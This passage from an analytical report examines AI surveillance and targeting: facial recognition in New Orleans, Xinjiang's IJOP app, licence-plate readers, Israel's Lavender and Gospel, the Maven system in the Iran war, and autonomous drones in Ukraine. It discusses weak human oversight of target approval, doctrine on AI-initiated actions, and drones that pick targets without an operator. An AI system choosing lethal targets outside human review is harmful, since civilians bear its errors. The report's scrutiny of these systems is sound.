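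The officers' preference for the private network is understandable. According to the department's records, the official procedure had helped in only one case that led to an arrest since October 2022, and investigators complained that it was slow. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests over roughly the same period. Nobody can verify that number, because the city keeps no count and Lagarde publishes only a small fraction of his successful matches. His posts may understate how often the system helped, and they don't show how often it picked the wrong person.

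The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, warned in 2022 that nothing in the ordinance would ensure the public learned of violations, and the warning proved accurate. Police chief Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 after a captain raised them in a review, but by then the Post had been requesting records about them for two months.

### The defence of the network

Supporters argue that police only received tips. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compares Lagarde to a neighbour who sees a crime from her window and reports it. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, told Schirm (2025) that the ordinance lets police use a match if they neither requested it nor controlled the system, so "technically, no law was broken".

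This is a reasonable defence when officers receive an alert they did not ask for. It is weaker when officers had installed an app to receive the alerts, and weaker still when a detective asked Lagarde for help. The police manual requires officers to send every facial recognition request through the department's intelligence unit.

Lagarde says his system is more accountable than one run by the government, because the people who host his cameras can unplug them if he abuses their trust. He also says he asks police for a case number with each request and deletes video after about 30 days. The hosts do have that power, but they have no list of the people the system has misidentified, and those people cannot unplug the cameras themselves. As a private body, Project NOLA is exempt from public records laws, which Lagarde presents as a protection for people in the footage. The city's chief public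 defender, Danny Engelberg, objects that Project NOLA does not have to share evidence about matches that could be critical in court.

The best argument for the network is that it finds dangerous people quickly. When ten inmates escaped from a jail in May 2025, the cameras detected two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the public alert, according to Schirm, and police soon caught both. Lagarde describes a woman wanted for sex trafficking whom the cameras detected seven times during the pause before officers arrested her.

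Schirm also tested the system with Lagarde, who put his own face on the watchlist and walked through the French Quarter with her for 90 minutes. The cameras flagged him 74 times. The test shows that the network can follow a person on the list, but it didn't measure how often the software flags people who aren't. The result also makes the "hundreds of hits" that Lagarde reports on busy days hard to interpret, because at that rate five people walking around for an afternoon could account for all of them.

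### After the pause

The pause stopped the alerts on officers' phones, but Project NOLA's staff still received them and passed suspects' locations to police by phone, text and e-mail. In September 2025 Lagarde told Axios he was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies. In December he said he also sent "unsolicited" tips to the city's police, because he keeps track of whom they are looking for.

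Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer, obtained thousands of pages from the police through records requests. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an article for the national ACLU, Stanley (2026) reports that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects and asking for his help in November 2025. That month Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account.

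Wollenweber (2025) wrote in *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* that the department had claimed to have no records of using facial recognition. The department later dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, replying that sending the photographs was not a "use" of the technology. If asking someone else to match a face doesn't count as use, the claim to have no records can be true, and the reporting rules cover almost nothing that happened.

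The e-mails are good evidence that the practice continued, but they don't show how much. Wollenweber says the department never ordered officers to stop. But Project NOLA told Biometric Update that police requests for video had fallen by nearly 80% since May 2025 because supervisors had threatened officers with discipline. Both accounts may be right if the warnings were informal. Stanley presumes the practice was continuing in April 2026 but acknowledges that he has no proof, since Wollenweber had received no records from after November.

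The council has not settled the matter. A proposed ordinance would have allowed police to use live recognition, run by the department or a contractor, under reporting rules, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025. An undated New Orleans Police Department draft, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would let officers use the technology to locate people, for example when there is a valid arrest warrant. Kirkpatrick had promised a review of how many officers used the alerts, how many arrests followed and how often the matches seemed wrong. In September 2026 an opinion article in The Lens, *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology*, complained that the department had held nobody accountable.

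### The police app in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a policing system in Xinjiang, north-west China, combines data about residents and flags people it classes as potentially threatening. Police and other officials connect to it through a phone app. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and reverse-engineered it, working back from the finished program to the instructions inside it. The work took 14 months, with help from the German security firm Cure53, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App*.

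The platform's sources include facial recognition cameras, sensors that pick up wifi devices, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek. Officers also use the app to file personal details and any behaviour they consider suspicious. Much of the behaviour that could get a person flagged was lawful or trivial, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or a phone registered to somebody else. Officers then received instructions through the app to investigate the person and report back. Officials detained some of the flagged people and sent them to political education camps, as Human Rights Watch first reported in 2018.

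People decided whom to detain, so a human was formally in the loop. The app's code can't show how often officers investigated a flag and dismissed it, or what happened to those who did. Accounts of how people treated the flags have to come from those involved, as they do for Lavender, the Israeli software that proposes people as military targets.

The Chinese authorities present the wider crackdown as a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". Human Rights Watch calls the surveillance illegal and says the campaign has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression. The method is poor even for the authorities' stated purpose of stopping violence, because people planning violence are so rare. As with detecting attacks on a computer network, most flags would be false alarms even if the platform flagged only a small share of harmless people.

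Errors in this system are also hard to define. A flag for high electricity use may be accurate and still lead officers to visit someone who owns an old heater. Better sensors would not reduce mistakes of this kind.

Reverse engineering has an advantage over brochures and official statements because programmers wrote the code for police officers, not the public. It reveals what the app prompted officers to record and which tasks it could assign them. It reveals much less about the central computers that combined the data. For instance, the app shows that the platform reacted to "unusual" electricity use, but not whether it compared that use with a fixed limit or one it kept revising. Code from 2018 also cannot establish whether the platform still runs or which rules it now follows. A recent copy of the app or dated records of new flags would be much better evidence.

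### Licence-plate readers and their search logs

A licence-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate to text and stores it with the time and place. If the plate is on a "hot list", for example of stolen cars, the system alerts the police, and an officer decides whether to stop the car. Officers can also search the stored records to find out where a car has been, including cars that nobody suspected of anything when they were photographed. The readers only respond to passing vehicles, and people change which plates trigger alerts by editing the hot list.

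Police in Atlanta have access to 730 license plate readers operated by Flock Safety, Axon and Genetec. An estimated 2,000 people, including some civilians, can use the network, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta City Council members still wary of Atlanta’s surveillance tech* (2026). A department-wide audit found several dozen questionable searches, and in September 2026 Mayor Andre Dickens proposed changes to the city's policy on Flock.

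Several dozen questionable searches may be a very small share of the total. If each of the 2,000 users made one search per working day, they would make about 500,000 a year, and 50 questionable ones would be 0.01% of them. But the audit gives only a minimum for misuse, because an auditor can recognise only searches whose log entries look wrong. An officer who wants to know where a former partner parks can enter a real case number and a plausible reason, and the entry will look the same as one for a proper search.

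Darin Schierbaum, the police chief, answers that the city has changed its policies to deter misuse, and that cameras and plate readers have helped detectives solve more than 60% of the year's homicides. That figure could include cases in which detectives checked a camera but would have found the killer anyway. Council member Liliana Bakhtiari objected that the city had installed readers for six years without regulations. City staff could not give the council a detailed list of the department's surveillance technology or its exact cost, which makes the technology difficult for the council to oversee.

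People also can't use a log to trace misuse unless each user has a separate account. Wollenweber told Stanley that users of Project NOLA's system had shared passwords and accounts for years, so even a complete record of searches might not show who made them.

Search logs are weaker still as evidence of mistaken alerts. A camera may read an 8 as a B, or a stolen car may stay on the hot list after its owner has recovered it. Officers could then stop an innocent driver without anyone misusing the system, and an audit of searches would not reveal the error. To count such errors, officers would have to record after each stop whether the camera had read the plate correctly and whether the car still belonged on the list.

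## Testimony and official statements on AI systems that propose military targets

Some armed forces use software that sorts surveillance data much as the police platform in Xinjiang does, but a person the military software flags may face an air strike. A target nomination system gathers intelligence, such as phone records, drone footage and satellite images, and links the pieces about the same person or place. It then scores and ranks possible targets and passes the list to an analyst or commander. If the analyst or commander approves a target, staff choose a weapon and a crew carries out the attack.

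At least formally, a person approves each strike that these systems propose, so the systems are not autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) classes Israel's tools as data processing systems for this reason. How much control the person has depends on what they review, how long they spend on it, and how often they reject a proposal.

### How Israel's tools select people and buildings

Lavender scores people, and the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such tools during the war in Gaza. They said that in earlier wars the military bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and its list of such targets held a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing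 as a target, regardless of rank. Analysts then needed the names of tens of thousands of people, most of them junior men whom Israel had not tracked.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for the same ones in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. His examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, though in wartime many people change phones because they have lost or broken the old one.

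Human Rights Watch identified the probable method, positive unlabelled learning, from a presentation by another Unit 8200 officer. Developers using this method train a model on some confirmed cases, here known militants, and a large group of people whose status is uncertain. Without a confirmed group of civilians, they can't simply count how many civilians the model misclassifies. They have to investigate each person in a sample of its results.

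The score ranks people, and somebody has to set the threshold for marking them. Four of the officers told Abraham that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. A senior officer, "B.", said this was a peak and that the number changed with the threshold. On days with too few targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The public sources don't show whether the model also changed during the war, through retraining or online learning.

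Another tool, Where's Daddy?, ran continuously. It tracked the phones of marked people and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm any other technical details.

The military has been more open about the Gospel. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes a military statement of 2 November 2023 saying that the system produces targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the AI-based targeting centre generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas in the past the military had at times produced 50 a year. A source who worked at the centre compared it to a factory whose staff had "no time to delve deep into the target".

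### Twenty seconds for each name

To approve an attack on someone at home, an officer once had to cross-check the evidence that the target was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was there. Abraham's sources say that about two weeks into the war, the military let officers adopt Lavender's results for junior targets without examining the underlying intelligence. They say this came after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had marked 90% of them correctly.

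According to the sources, the only remaining check was for an officer to make sure that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to a woman, but not if he had given it to another man. B. said that phones passed to a son, a brother or another man caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

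Like Microsoft's 99% for its cyber defences, the 90% figure measures precision. Applied to 37,000 people, it implies 3,700 errors. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. These figures count people on the list, not people killed, since the military did not bomb everyone Lavender marked.

The true error rate may have been higher for two reasons. First, precision measured at one threshold may not hold at a lower one, and B. said that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Second, a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted such people as correct results.

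The size of Lavender's list, 37,000 people, also raises doubts. +972 Magazine reports an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, who would make up only about 81% of the list even if Lavender had found all of them. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered, could account for some of the difference.

At 20 seconds per name, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours of work. Kochavi said the targeting centre had hundreds of officers and soldiers. Working eight hours a day, 200 of them could have spent an hour on every name and finished in just over three weeks. An hour may be too short to establish that someone is a militant, and some of the staff had other jobs, but the calculation suggests that the 20 seconds reflected a choice about how fast to attack. One officer defended the choice, telling Abraham that a junior militant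 did not justify the time and that the military had to live with the errors.

By these accounts, people made the important decisions before anyone looked at a particular name. They set the threshold, decided whom to track and fixed how many civilians a strike on a junior militant was allowed to kill. Two sources said this limit was 15 or 20. Senior commanders did not always make these decisions. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Oversight had come to consist mostly of authorising strikes in advance, although a person still approved each one.

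### What the Israeli military denies

In its reply, printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It says that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The military also says that it examines "exceptional incidents" afterwards, but gives no number or results.

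Some of this can be true alongside the officers' testimony. The military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did.

The two accounts also conflict directly on whether the military uses AI to identify terrorist operatives. The military says that it uses no AI system that does this or tries to predict whether someone is an operative. But in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 publicly described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The military may have stopped using the tool before the war, but its denial is hard to accept without an explanation of what happened to the tool.

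Later work gives stronger evidence that the tools exist and were widely used than it does for the reported numbers. Sophia Goodfriend wrote in the London Review of Books that her sources confirmed that the military had used Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? widely in Gaza. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military had used them, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence. Fortune (2024) repeated the 90% figure and the claim that review took a few seconds, but noted that it could not verify the unnamed sources' claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

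The claims also differ in how many sources support them. Four sources gave the figure of 37,000, and several described the check that a target was a man. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer describing his own work, so other units may have been more or less careful.

### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can propose and rank targets, identify the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggest a route and a weapon. In late 2024 its makers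 added Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS.

The United States used Maven in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while officers planned the campaign. During the fighting, it also helped evaluate strikes. Separate human review is more important because the system that proposed a target could also help evaluate the strike on it.

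The number of targets that came from AI is much less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. These claims differ because officers can reject a suggested target, and software can help plan an attack on a target that people chose years earlier. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while people compile the lists of fixed sites.

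Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, said that AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that staff normally nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. In principle, this is a stronger check than a sailor can make at a Phalanx console. But no official has published how long the reviews took in the campaign or how many proposals the reviewers rejected.

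### AI agents and the April 2026 doctrine

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would build a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". In its published statements, the Pentagon doesn't specify which steps the agents will carry out alone. An agent that only writes the summary a commander reads would still influence whether the commander approves a target, much as a security agent that closes alerts influences what analysts investigate.

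On the same day, Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The latter would put a human on the loop. The Pentagon adds that the speed of future wars and its adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

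A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement is compatible with the doctrine, because the official described current practice and the new chapter describes a possible future. The statement's meaning also depends on the word "critical", which the official did not define. The word "actions" in the doctrine is just as vague, since an AI system could initiate an action by sending a drone to take another look at a building or by firing a missile.

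Other, more cautious passages in the doctrine warn against relying on AI output without human oversight and hold commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. CSIS argues that software able to select targets and direct force should itself count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. The directive was already due for revision.

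### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. Iranian state media have given higher totals.

The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2016 the school had its own walls and entrances. According to the Washington Post, a preliminary American investigation indicated that US forces carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error about the location. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the reported use of outdated data a failure to take all feasible precautions.

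The error seems to have gone uncorrected despite several chances to fix it. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. A US official told the Associated Press that the staff who developed targets did not know the building was a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). A former Pentagon employee said that everyone knew the lists of protected sites were out of date, but that staff cuts had stopped work on updating them.

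Nobody has established that AI caused the strike. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible, and Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target lists. Klare writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list", but he calls AI's role unclear. The other accounts of the preliminary findings mention old data but no AI-generated list. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. But hundreds of locations were added to the target set shortly before the war, and the newspaper could not determine whether the school was one of them.

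Maven could also have been used for verification. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, investigators are examining the agency that supplies satellite images for checking old targets, and that agency uses Maven. This doesn't show that anyone used Maven to check the school. The military had finished much of its investigation by early July 2026 but had not published the findings.

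AI may also have played a less direct role. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence at Minab, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the campaign's speed and scale. This is plausible, but planners had decades to prepare for a war with Iran, and they had the most time to examine a site on the first day's list.

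### Whether the tools make strikes more precise

Supporters say that software can find relevant facts that people miss. The school in Minab, for example, appeared in public sources, and even a scan of Iranian business listings found it. Some targeting experts want software that compares each target with services such as Google Maps and flags any conflict for a person to review. On Gaza, B. gave a different reason to prefer a machine, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

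Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the military already had a simple version of the proposed safeguard. Because people can ignore warnings, a better version would block approval until somebody had looked at a recent image.

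Critics argue that human approval means little when so many targets are processed so quickly. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also warns that people may rely too much on machine outputs and cut their review short.

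A system that gets a smaller share of its targets wrong can still make more errors in total if it produces many more targets. If analysts produce 50 targets a year and get 10% wrong, they make five errors. A machine that produces 100 a day and gets 1% wrong makes 11 errors in 11 days. The total falls only if the error rate drops by a larger factor than the number of targets rises. Supporters can fairly reply that the comparison should be with what an army would have done without the machine, and that it might have bombed as much with worse information.

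Past campaigns give that reply some support. The Gaza figures come from +972 Magazine, and the Iran figure comes from the White House, as Klare reports it.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
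| Israel in Gaza, first five days of the 2023 war | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | over 13,000 | 38 | 342 |

Israel struck targets no faster in 2021, when it had an AI-based centre, than in 2012, before the centre existed. The rate rose sharply in 2023, before the military gave general approval to Lavender's lists, so Lavender can't have caused the increase, though the Gospel may have contributed. The first days of a campaign are also usually the most intense, and armies may count targets differently.

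The tools seem to have allowed such a pace to last longer. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In the war that began in 2023, an officer told Abraham, "the targets never end". Running out of targets had forced a pause, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard, and with a longer list a pause depends on someone deciding to stop.

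Another defence is that commanders, not software, make these choices. Lavender did not require 20-second checks or set the number of civilians a strike could kill, and it would be far less dangerous with a high threshold and a day of research for each name. This is a good reason to hold commanders responsible, but the tool made the faster policy possible, since no staff could have compiled 37,000 names by hand in a few weeks. The 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander presents this speed as the purpose, describing people as a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them.

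The witnesses had first-hand knowledge, and some described their own part in the killing, which gives their accounts weight. But they may have wanted to shift blame to a machine or a superior, and a reporter chose whom to interview and what to print. Officials can see the full record but have strong reasons to publish only what helps them. None of the outsiders has seen the systems' logs.

Investigators could use those logs to settle much of the dispute. They could measure how long analysts spent on each target and what share they rejected, if the software records when an analyst opens a file, which evidence they view and what they decide. A low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals were good or that nobody was really checking them. An armed force could find out which by adding known civilians to the queue during an exercise and counting how many its analysts approve as targets.

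## Battlefield evidence on drones that complete an attack by themselves

In Ukraine, pilots often lose radio contact with their drones in the last few hundred metres before the target, so both sides now use software that finishes the flight. Some Russian drones, and possibly some Ukrainian ones, also appear to select their own targets. Soldiers, manufacturers and officials have described these weapons in public, and Ukrainian specialists have taken captured ones apart.

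### Why jamming drives the technology

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by watching video from its camera, usually to crash the drone and its explosive charge into a target. The video and the steering commands travel by radio. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

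A drone flying at 100 km/h needs nine seconds to cross 250 metres. In that time, a truck driving across its path at 40 km/h moves 100 metres, so the drone has to detect and follow the truck rather than hold its course. Software can help even without jamming, because the signal may lag by two to three seconds, during which the truck moves 22 to 33 metres.

Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, so jamming doesn't work on them. But the cable adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and flies for less time, as CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* points out.

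### From the pilot's mark to the impact

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used terminal guidance systems in Ukraine. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, then flies the drone towards the target area while monitoring the signal strength. If jamming disrupts the link, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has left the jammed zone. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. From that point the software flies the drone, though the pilot can still adjust its path slightly with the control stick for as long as the link lasts.

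A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law works in much the same way and costs $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck on the screen. One algorithm tracks the truck through the video, and another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the company's software takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone would cover in 18 seconds at 100 km/h.

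Software can follow an object without identifying it. Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, locks on to a moving shape that stands out from its background, but does not classify it as a tank or a truck. If a civilian van drove between the drone and the marked vehicle, such software might follow the van, and a pilot who had lost contact with the drone would not know it had switched targets.

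With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target but cannot intervene once the link has failed. When a drone searches for its own target, its crew sends it to an area without marking anything. Its software compares the camera images with categories it has learned, such as trucks or fuel tanks, and the drone attacks something that matches. That makes it an autonomous weapon system, unlike a drone that can only pursue a target its pilot has marked.

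### How often guided drones hit

Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10–15% of the time, though highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. According to the study, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since hitting a target takes about eight attempts on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. But they probably come from the same interviews, so neither confirms the other. Some interviewees also sell the equipment.

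The benefit is smaller for the best pilots, whose success rate would roughly double. The benefit also depends on what counts as success. The makers of one kit, ZIR, claim a precision of about 90 cm, but the study's general assessment is that guided drones should hit a tank or trench, though not necessarily at its weakest point.

Ukraine's defence ministry has since run an official test, which Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* dates to September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Six of the seven companies taking part passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts.

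If a drone hits with probability *p*, it passes this test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A 75% hit rate gives an 84% chance of passing, so about six of the seven companies would be expected to pass. But at a 60% hit rate, there is still a 23% chance that six or more of the seven would pass. The result is therefore consistent with the interview figures but does not establish them. The ministry's description also mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic.

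In the same announcement, the ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it didn't give the number of strikes for either period. Fitting ten times as many drones with the same modules could produce that increase without any improvement in accuracy.

### What is in service

Both sides widely use terminal guidance. Ukrainian units strike targets with more than 70 different systems that use AI and computer vision, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, a statement that LB.ua (2026) also reported in August. The ministry is counting designs and does not give the number of drones. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it acquired that year. The share has presumably grown since, but it is unclear how close it is to the ministry's goal of 100%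 of drones at the front.

Charter97's *NYT* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a New York Times article, describes the Bumblebee, a Ukrainian drone that continues its attack after losing contact with the operator. Developers and soldiers say it has flown thousands of missions. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Russian Molniya-2 drone in September 2025 and says every mass-produced version has basic AI functions by default. Not every launch would have relied on them, because a pilot with a good link can steer the drone all the way to the target.

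The evidence that Ukrainian drones search for targets by themselves comes mostly from analysts' statements. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, told the BBC in May 2026 that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones "towards a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them to military targets they found there. The ministry maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. Both statements can be true if Hornet operators confirm each target over a radio link. Otherwise, the ministry must be counting the choice of an area and a category of target as the final decision, which is only pre-authorisation.

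### Russian drones that seem to choose for themselves

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its analysis of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. The drone navigates without satellites by comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones, and it carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the agency said the drone could search for and select targets autonomously. But operators could also fly it manually over a Ukrainian mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media's report on the same analysis.

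Later wrecks gave stronger evidence of autonomy. V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. In March 2025, a CSIS study of Ukraine had found no real autonomy on the battlefield.

The study of Russia also describes an attack in May 2025, in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This is weaker evidence, because an outsider would need the mission plan to know that the drones had left their route, and V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected them. The study suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings, but describes this as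 unconfirmed.

The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when about six drones flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. One of them struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Hindustan Times, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Two contained Jetson Orin computers, which the Russians had not encrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code that specified what to attack.

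The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drones in flight. The target is less certain. Investigators say the software most likely chose the station's propane tanks, but they had to infer this from the code because the drone missed. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* says only that the software "appeared" to select a target visually. People had chosen the petrol station, and the software seems to have selected an object within it.

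It is also unclear whether a pilot's choice of target would have saved the three people, because the drone killed them when it missed its target. A pilot with a working link might also have missed, or might have noticed people sheltering by the wall and called off the attack.

By October 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, was saying that Ukraine detected dozens of Molniya-type drones a day near Zaporizhzhia that could find targets on their own (UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). Specialists cannot have recovered every one and read its software, and a drone that transmits nothing may be searching for a target or flying to a fixed point.

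The table separates drones in use from those in trials or only announced. The trials listed for The Fourth Law were under way in early 2025, and some of that technology may since have entered service.

| Status | Finishing an attack on a target the pilot marked | Searching an area and choosing a target |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded in numbers | FPV modules, Bumblebee, Molniya | Possibly Hornet and newer Molniya-type drones, on the word of an analyst and an official |
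| Fielded, number unknown | Some Lancets, by one operator's account | V2U, the Zaporizhzhia drones |
| In trials | The Fourth Law's automatic bomb release | The Fourth Law's automatic targeting; Russia's Shahed MS001, by a Ukrainian official's account |
| Announced | Guidance on every Ukrainian frontline drone | The Fourth Law's sentry drones, which would take off by themselves to ram incoming drones |

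Tom's Hardware reported the claim about the MS001, a version of the long-range Shahed attack drone. Swarms are another common promise. Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised an aircraft that would lead as many as ten smaller drones, but CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya, and what wreckage can prove

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with rotors, became famous as perhaps the first weapon to hunt people by itself. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on the previous year's fighting in Libya, where forces loyal to the warlord Khalifa Haftar had retreated from Tripoli. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. This describes how the weapon was set up, but does not show that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked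 anyone without human help.

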